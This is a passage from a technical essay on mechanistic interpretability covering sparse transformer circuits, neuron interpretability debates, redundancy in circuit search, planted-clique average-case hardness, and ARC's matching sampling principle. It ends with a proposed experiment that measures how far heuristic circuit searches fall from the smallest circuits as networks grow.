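Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many components as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They replaced each removed component's value with its average over the general training data. This is stricter than using the average over the task's own sentences, because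 it also removes the information those sentences have in common.

The circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on its training data. Part of this gap arises because Gao and colleagues counted every nonzero weight between two components in the circuit as an edge, and almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero. Five neurons that each read from ten places therefore have 50 edges in a dense model, even if only a few of those edges matter. The mask could remove components but not single edges, so a search over edges might find smaller circuits in the dense model and narrow the gap.

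The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

This circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model, which gives a rough measure of its modularity. Gao and colleagues think it might be possible to find such a circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that tracks how deeply lists are nested, because its six main parts have 283 connections. The evidence on modularity is weaker still in dense models. Circuits for different tasks often share MLP blocks, although those blocks are large enough that they could contain separate groups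 of neurons.

The nesting circuit averages a signal for open brackets over everything the model has read so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Dense models may therefore use a similar mechanism, which would mean that sparse training makes some structure easier to see without creating it.

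Other results show that a network's structure depends on how it is trained. Making the weights sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

To find the circuits, Gao and colleagues still ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune its settings, and they removed some leftover components by hand. Ranking components by gradient attribution takes less computation than learning a mask, but even in these networks it gave much larger circuits at every target loss.

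Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. The researchers are instead trying to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between the two models' activations. In one early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

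### Can people read the individual weights?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for individual MLP weights with a single role by setting one weight to zero at a time. A language model read the passages where this changed the transformer's predictions most and wrote a short program to predict where the weight matters.

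The test switches the weight off everywhere except where the program predicts it will matter. If removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only at the predicted places leaves a rise of 0.0002, the program accounts for 80% of the effect. A weight passes if the program recovers at least 75% of the effect, restoring the weight only at the other places recovers at most 25%, and the program selects no more than half of the text.

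The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed, first on the text the language model used to write the program and then reliably across ten samples of new text.

| Model | Original text | New text, reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
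| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so sparse training probably explains most of the difference between them. Most of the dense models' apparent successes disappeared on new text, which shows how easily a plausible description can fit the examples it was based on.

In all four models, the effects of single weights ranged from above 10^−3 to below 10^−6, and effects below 10^−6 are too small to distinguish from noise. Few weights in the dense models had effects near the top of that range. A dense network can spread a computation over many weights that each matter very little, so a search over single weights has only weak signals to guide it.

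### Neurons with one main job

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that ordinary dense models are far more readable than most researchers believe. Dense models seem hard to read partly because of polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several apparently unrelated things. Many researchers attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

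Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He helped make it a standard example of arbitrary mixing, but he now thinks it detects a V shape, because the corner of a pool table also activates it and round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision to the essay clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

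He calls this pattern recursive generalisation: a neuron starts with one concept and grows related offshoots. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The extracts from the essay on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog include results from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The audit counts "poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

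He also returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret only 1.7% of them in a 2023 project at OpenAI, but now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The margin of error for that sample is about four percentage points, but there is more uncertainty about what counts as one meaning. Mowshowitz warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

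Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, raised a similar objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture.

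A description such as "V shapes, with related offshoots" is loose enough to fit many exceptions. The tests on single weights were stricter, because a description had to predict the weight's effect on new text and exclude most other places. Those tests do not refute Cammarata, since neurons are different units from weights and his main audit covers a much larger model. But a similar test on a random sample of Qwen's neurons would be more convincing than a judgement about whether each one has a main job. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper.

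Another LessWrong post, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, describes three ways for neurons to have several meanings without superposition. This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons such as the cat and car detector were poor evidence for superposition. Clean neurons wouldn't rule superposition out, though, because features can also overlap in the running total that carries information between layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, this total has 4,096 dimensions, about one for every 112 MLP neurons. The neurons' outputs must therefore overlap, and a later neuron may pick up a little from many earlier ones. This may partly explain why the verb agreement circuit needed so few neurons and so many edges.

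### Readable neurons and hard searches

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, circuits could still be hard to find. Every neuron in the clique network from the hardness proof has one exact function. For example, one neuron activates when point A is present, and another when the line from A to B is present. A person could label the whole network correctly in minutes, but finding its smallest faithful circuit would still mean solving the clique problem, because the labels don't show which combination of neurons to choose.

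Labels could still make typical searches easier. If neurons have accurate descriptions, a researcher studying verb agreement can start with those that detect plural nouns or promote plural verbs, much as the Dallas study reduced 257 neurons to 23. The shorter list might be small enough for a solver or for exact patching of pairs. But this works only if the neurons that matter have descriptions that sound relevant. In the Hindustan Times' illustration of Nanda's worry, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and a researcher would not suspect this from either description.

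Cammarata's own proposal is to explain the whole network instead of searching for a circuit. He argues that this may be easier than explaining only the parts that interest us, because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours. Labelling n neurons takes n labels, while choosing a circuit means choosing among 2^n subsets, so the hardness theorems do not apply to the labelling. Even with every neuron labelled, a researcher would still need some kind of search to learn which neurons are sufficient for a given behaviour.

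### Redundancy helps and misleads

Networks, including the sparse models, often contain more than one component that can do the same job. In the nesting circuit, attention layers 2 and 3 write nearly the same signal to the same place. When Gao and colleagues set layer 3's contribution to zero, the loss rose by 0.004, but when they replaced it with a scaled copy of layer 2's, the loss rose by only 0.0007. They therefore dropped layer 3 from the circuit and scaled up layer 2 to compensate. A search that can only delete components could not have made this simplification.

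Redundancy can make faithful circuits common. Suppose a computation has five steps, and each step has its own three interchangeable components, for 15 components in total. A circuit is faithful if it includes at least one component for each step. Each step has 7 acceptable subsets out of 8, so 7^5 = 16,807 of the 32,768 possible circuits are faithful, which is more than half. The smallest faithful circuits have five components, and there are 3^5 = 243 of them.

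Yet testing components one at a time detects none of this. Ablating a single component (noising) has no effect because two others still perform its step. Restoring a single component to a fully ablated network (denoising) has no effect because the other four steps are still missing. The two methods usually compensate for each other's weaknesses, but here both give every component a score of zero.

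Integrated gradients give all 15 components the same positive score because they are symmetric. This correctly identifies them all as relevant, but if small errors decide the top five, those five will cover all the steps only about 8% of the time (243 of 3,003 combinations). Greedy deletion always succeeds because it removes components until each step has only one left, which is then clearly necessary. ACDC can exploit redundancy in this way, unlike a ranking based on separate tests.

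Backups in trained networks often compensate only partly, and only for some components. Suppose component P contributes 1.0 and its backups restore 70% of that when P is ablated, while component Q contributes 0.4 and has no backup. Ablation gives P an effect of 0.3 and Q an effect of 0.4, so it ranks Q above P even though P contributes more.

A similar reversal occurs in GPT-2 small. Ordinary patching gives the backup name movers a larger effect than the main ones, but the main ones have the larger effect once the backups cannot respond to the ablation. A search that ranked heads by ordinary patching would therefore choose the backups over the heads that normally contribute most. The resulting circuit could still be faithful, because the backups can do the task, but it would be misleading about how the model usually does it.

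## What could an average-case analysis show?

Evidence from a handful of networks cannot establish that trained networks in general are easy to search. A theorem showing this would have to specify a probability distribution over networks and bound how often a fast algorithm fails on networks drawn from it. Bogdanov and Trevisan call this failure rate the error probability, the chance that an algorithm gives a wrong answer on an instance of a given size from the distribution. They also define a stronger goal, a heuristic scheme, in which the user can choose any acceptable failure rate, but lower rates take more computing time.

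An average-case theorem for circuits might be that, on networks with n components drawn from distribution D, method A runs in time proportional to n³ and, with probability at least 99%, returns a faithful circuit at most 10% larger than the smallest faithful one. The hard part is choosing a D that is simple enough to analyse and close enough to real networks for the result to be relevant to them.

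### Candidate distributions

The simplest average-case analysis would assume independent random weights, like those at the start of training. Theorists have good tools for these networks because sums over many independent weights are predictable. But a random network does nothing of interest, and it can have small circuits by chance. Suppose an output neuron adds up 10,000 contributions, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total is typically about 100 in size. If it is +100, there are 5,050 positive contributions, and any 100 of them give the same total. The smallest circuits therefore contain only 1% of the components and are trivial to find, but there are more than 10^200 of them, and none reflects any structure.

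Another choice is a random network in which a theorist has hidden, or planted, a known circuit. The theorist can then check results against that circuit and vary its size and the number of copies. The drawback is that the hiding method determines how hard the circuit is to find.

The distribution that matters in practice is the distribution of networks that training produces. It has no convenient formula, but anyone with enough compute can sample from it by rerunning the training recipe with a new random seed. Experiments can therefore estimate a heuristic's error probability on trained networks, even if nobody can prove anything about that probability.

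Theorists could instead analyse a simplified model of training. Furman and colleagues, studying why networks learn, require such a model to be able to represent targets that are hard to learn and to compute its outputs in a reasonable time. Deep linear networks, a popular simplification with no nonlinear steps, fail the first requirement, and infinitely wide networks generally fail the second. A model for studying circuits should likewise include some networks whose smallest circuit is hard to find, such as the clique network from the hardness proof.

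### Hiding a clique in a random graph

The planted clique problem shows what an average-case analysis can look like. Each pair of n nodes is connected independently with probability 1/2. Then k nodes are chosen at random and any missing edges between them are added, so that they form a clique. The task is to detect that the graph contains a planted clique or, more ambitiously, to identify its nodes.

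Random graphs contain cliques by chance, so a planted clique has to be larger than those to stand out. The standard threshold is 2 log₂ n, which is about 27 for 10,000 nodes. This formula describes very large graphs and is higher than necessary at this size. A random graph with 10,000 nodes contains about a dozen cliques of 21 nodes on average, and at most one graph in 400 or so contains a clique of 22. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), the threshold is proven for detecting a planted clique and expected to hold for identifying its nodes.

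Above the threshold, an exhaustive search works in principle, but 10,000 nodes have about 10^80 subsets of 27. Even a search that builds up cliques one node at a time would go through about 2 × 10^20 cliques, which would take about 7,000 years at a billion per second.

Fast methods look for a statistical trace of the clique instead. The simplest counts each node's lines. An ordinary node has about 5,000, give or take 50. Planting the clique adds about k/2 lines to each of its nodes, since each already had lines to about half of the others. If k is 100, the gain is 50, and about 1,600 ordinary nodes have at least as many lines as a typical planted one. The clique would need several hundred nodes for this method to find it.

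Methods that combine information from the whole graph do better. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) reviews them. One method computes the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which nodes share a line. It detects cliques of about √n nodes or more, which is 100 in this graph, so people often give √n as the limit for efficient methods.

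However, the exact limit is a multiple of √n that depends on the method. In message passing, each node repeatedly updates an estimate of whether it belongs to the clique, using its neighbours' estimates. This finds cliques of about 0.61√n nodes or more, or 61 nodes. Kunisky and Mao lower the limit to 0.33√n, or 33 nodes, with an algorithm that takes about as long as multiplying two n × n matrices.

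Guessing members of the clique makes it possible to find even smaller cliques. A clique of 50 nodes, for example, is too small for message passing to find directly. But if we guess one member correctly and keep only its neighbours, the other 49 members remain, while only about half of the ordinary nodes do. The clique now has 49 nodes in a graph of about 5,000, or 0.69 times the square root of the graph's size, which is large enough for message passing to find. One node in 200 belongs to the clique, so several hundred random guesses are almost certain to include a member. Each further correct guess halves the graph again. Efficient methods can therefore find cliques whose size is any fixed fraction of √n, but their running time grows as a higher power of n when the fraction is smaller.

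| Nodes in the graph | Stands out in principle (2 log₂ n) | Kunisky and Mao's fast method (0.33√n) | Message passing (0.61√n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 27 | 33 | 61 |
| 1 million | 40 | 332 | 607 |
| 1 trillion | 80 | 332,000 | 607,000 |

The formulas are reliable only for large graphs, so the top row is a rough guide. The gap is small there but widens quickly as the graph grows. In decades of searching, researchers have found no efficient method that works when the clique's size is a vanishing fraction of √n. They have proved that several broad families of algorithms fail in this range. The claim that every efficient algorithm fails there is still a conjecture, and nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP.

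### From planted cliques to planted circuits

The hardness proof for circuits turns any graph into a network, so it also turns planted cliques into planted circuits. A random graph with 10,000 nodes has about 25 million edges, and the corresponding network has a neuron for each node and each edge. If the graph hides a clique of 40 nodes and the output neuron's bias matches that size, the smallest faithful circuit has 822 neurons: 780 for edges, 40 for nodes, the input and the output. A method that usually found this circuit would usually find the clique. So if the planted clique conjecture is true, finding the smallest circuit is hard on average for large networks of this kind when the clique is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. An average-case analysis can thus give a hardness result too, although this one again applies to networks whose weights a theorist chose.

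The density of the planted subgraph also matters. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) describes earlier work on planting arbitrary subgraphs, which found a gap between what is possible and what fast methods achieve only when the subgraph's density exceeds the logarithm of its number of nodes. If density means edges per node, a 40-node clique has a density of 19.5, far above the logarithm of 40, which is 3.7. The quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found in their sparse transformer has 9 edges and 12 nodes, so its density is 0.75, below the logarithm of 12, which is 2.5.

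If most circuits are this sparse, the theory of planted subgraphs gives no reason to expect a gap between what fast and slow methods can find. But there can also be no gap because no method works, however slow. Patterns with 12 nodes and 9 edges occur by chance all over a random graph, so nobody could tell which one was planted. In a real network, the sizes of the weights give a search information that a plain graph lacks.

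Trained networks can also contain several circuits for the same behaviour. *Multiple Planted Structures Below √n* (2026) studies graphs that hide t separate structures with k nodes each. Its lower bounds depend on the total number of planted nodes, kt, much as the bounds for a single clique depend on its size. When each copy is much smaller than √n but the copies together are much larger, the paper conjectures that detection becomes feasible once tk² reaches about n. With 30-node cliques, this takes about 11 copies in a graph of 10,000 nodes and about 1,100 in a graph of a million. Redundancy would therefore help a search, but a few extra copies in a large network would not be enough.

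### How rarely a fast heuristic can err

Adolfi and colleagues do not choose a distribution. To rule out algorithms that are fast and correct on all but a small number of instances, they cite a survey by Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*. Its theorems concern err(n), the number of n-bit strings on which an algorithm gives the wrong answer, where each string encodes an instance of a yes-or-no problem. The table shows what would follow if err(n) were small for a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm on any NP-hard problem.

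| Limit on err(n) | Consequence |
|---|---|
| A polynomial, such as n³ | P = NP |
| A quasi-polynomial, such as n^(log n) | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm, and the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP are equal |
| Eventually below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0 | The polynomial hierarchy, the tower of classes that includes NP and Σ₂ᵖ, collapses |

Complexity theorists consider all three consequences very unlikely. The same limits apply to algorithms that sometimes answer "don't know", if those answers count as errors.

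Even the largest of these limits allows errors on only a tiny proportion of inputs. There are about 10^3010 strings of 10,000 bits, so an algorithm that was wrong on 2^100 of them, or about 10^30, would be wrong on about one in 10^2980.

For some NP-complete problems, an algorithm this accurate exists but is useless. Hemaspaandra and Williams describe how to construct such problems by padding, which adds m² + 2 ones to the end of each m-bit question in an NP-complete problem. A 100-bit question becomes a string of 10,102 bits. In the padded problem, the answer to any string not of this form is "no". Only 2^100 strings of 10,102 bits have this form, so an algorithm that always answers "no" makes at most 2^100 errors at that length. It doesn't help solve the original problem, because all its errors are on strings that encode questions from that problem.

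Trained networks are also a tiny share of all strings. Suppose a training recipe varies only in a 64-bit random seed and produces networks with 100 million 16-bit weights. It can produce at most 2^64 of the 2^1,600,000,000 possible strings of weights. A heuristic could be right on almost all strings and still fail on every network the recipe produces, or it could succeed on all of those networks and make the errors the theorems require on other strings. The theorems therefore cannot settle whether heuristics find the smallest circuits in trained networks.

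Hemaspaandra and Williams note that practical instances can be a "very restricted and highly structured subset" of a problem. They suggest that these instances may be compressible, meaning that a short program can generate them, as a chip design generates the much longer formulas that SAT solvers check. Some trained networks, such as the small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, fit this description because their training code and random seed determine every weight.

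Compressibility alone does not make a problem easy, though. A quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for all highly compressible formulas would make the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP equal. Standard solvers also fail on some very regular formulas, such as the false claim that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Explaining why circuits are easy to find would therefore require describing what training does, not just noting that a short program carried it out.

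### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a conjecture that covers every training recipe, but it concerns a network's average output, not its circuits. The usual way to estimate that average is sampling, or running the network on N random inputs and taking the mean. The expected squared error is the output's variance divided by N, so 100 samples give a typical error of a tenth of the output's standard deviation.

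According to the matching sampling principle, understanding a network's structure should be at least as good as sampling it. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter. Given the explanation, the estimator must meet these conditions for every N:

- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of the time for N runs of the network.
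- Its average squared error is at most 1/N of the output's variance.
- It is mechanistic, which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and does not extrapolate from sampled runs.

The last condition has no formal definition yet. The explanation also must not simply contain the answer. To prevent this, the network takes an additional input, the context, and the estimator has to predict the average output for a random context. The error is an average over contexts.

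ARC illustrates how structure can beat sampling with a detector that goes off only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A sampler would need about 10^18 runs to see it go off once. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the three.

This version of the principle requires only that an explanation exists, while the "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. For every training algorithm that turns a random seed into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into an explanation, in at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts. This is an average-case claim about trained networks, but it doesn't need a formula for their distribution, because the explaining algorithm has the seed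 and can follow the training run step by step. The claim covers every training algorithm, even one that constructs clique networks directly, so it doesn't depend on gradient descent avoiding hard instances.

Even so, it would give limited help with circuits, because ARC's explanations need not be small or readable. If the context listed the components to keep, the estimator could predict the average output of any proposed circuit, but the principle only requires it to be accurate on average over random contexts. The smallest faithful circuit is one exceptional subset among 2^n, and an estimator that is accurate for typical subsets could be badly wrong about it. ARC deliberately excludes adversarially chosen contexts because requiring accuracy on all of them would be too demanding.

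### Results for random and two-layer networks

ARC's strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The description includes each neuron's average and how pairs of neurons vary together. For more accuracy, the algorithm also tracks higher-order cumulants, which capture joint variation that pairwise statistics do not.

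For networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, the algorithm is provably faster than sampling by a factor of about n, the number of neurons per layer, if the required error is small enough. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

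The algorithm is particularly good at estimating rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. An event that rare would almost never occur in 5,695 samples.

These guarantees apply only to random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because partly trained weights are no longer random. They describe learned networks as a key challenge and expect to need access to the training run. They suggest treating the weights as the sum of a structured part, which training selected, and a random part. This would be a planted model whose planted structure comes from training, and it might give theorists a usable description of trained networks.

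ARC has also studied networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. Tracking low-order cumulants probably will not work here, because the output weights can make the higher-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead includes other quantities in the explanation and believes that an algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but still needed a fast way to approximate the infinite sum that gives the final estimate.

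### Measuring the gap as networks grow

Theory is far from covering trained networks, so the most useful next step is probably an experiment that measures how much larger heuristic circuits are than the smallest ones as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues compared greedy circuits with their hitting-set lower bound on one network of 34 neurons, which can't show how the gap changes with size. That change can be large. In the planted clique problem, the gap is barely visible at 10,000 nodes and enormous at a trillion.

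The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose a task, an ablation method and a faithfulness test, and keep them fixed.
2. Train about 30 networks with different seeds at each of several sizes, such as 24, 34, 68 and 136 components.
3. Run the same heuristics on every network, including greedy deletion, an attribution method and learned masks, and record the size of the faithful circuits they find.
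4. Find the size of the smallest circuit or a lower bound on it. With 24 components, a computer can test all 16.8 million subsets. Larger networks need the hitting-set bound.
5. Divide the heuristic size by the smallest size or the bound. A ratio of 1 proves that the heuristic found a smallest circuit.

Researchers could use two controls to test whether training makes a difference. For a random control, they would shuffle the weights within each layer of a trained network, preserving their sizes but destroying their arrangement, and look for circuits that reproduce the shuffled network's own outputs. For a planted control, they would insert a small circuit into a shuffled network, with weights strong enough to make it faithful. They could then shrink the planted circuit until the heuristics miss it to find the smallest size the heuristics can detect, as researchers have done for planted cliques.

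| Ratio in trained networks as size grows | Ratio in controls | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays near 1 | Rises | Training produces structure that the heuristics can use |
| Stays near 1 | Stays near 1 | Networks of these sizes are easy to search, whether trained or not |
| Rises | Rises | Training gives the heuristics little help |
| Rises | Stays near 1 | Training makes the search harder, perhaps by creating backups or components that cancel |

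A rising ratio would not be enough to show that the search is computationally hard, because the heuristics might be poor or the lower bound might fall further below the true minimum in larger networks. Giving the heuristics 10 and then 100 times more compute would help test whether they are poor. It would also help to record how long an exact solver takes to find the smallest circuit and prove that it is the smallest. If that time roughly doubled with every few additional components in trained networks, that would be more direct evidence of hardness.

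The bound is also slow to compute. With blocking sets of up to three components, as in Hadad and colleagues' experiment, there are 52,462 sets to check for 68 components and 419,356 for 136. At their limit of 30 seconds per check, a single machine could take up to 18 days for one 68-component network and 146 days for one with 136. The bound also requires a monotone test, which ordinary ablation does not provide. Under the tests that researchers normally use, only the 24-component networks would allow an exact answer, because a computer can try every subset. The largest networks in this plan would still have fewer components than GPT-2 small has attention heads.
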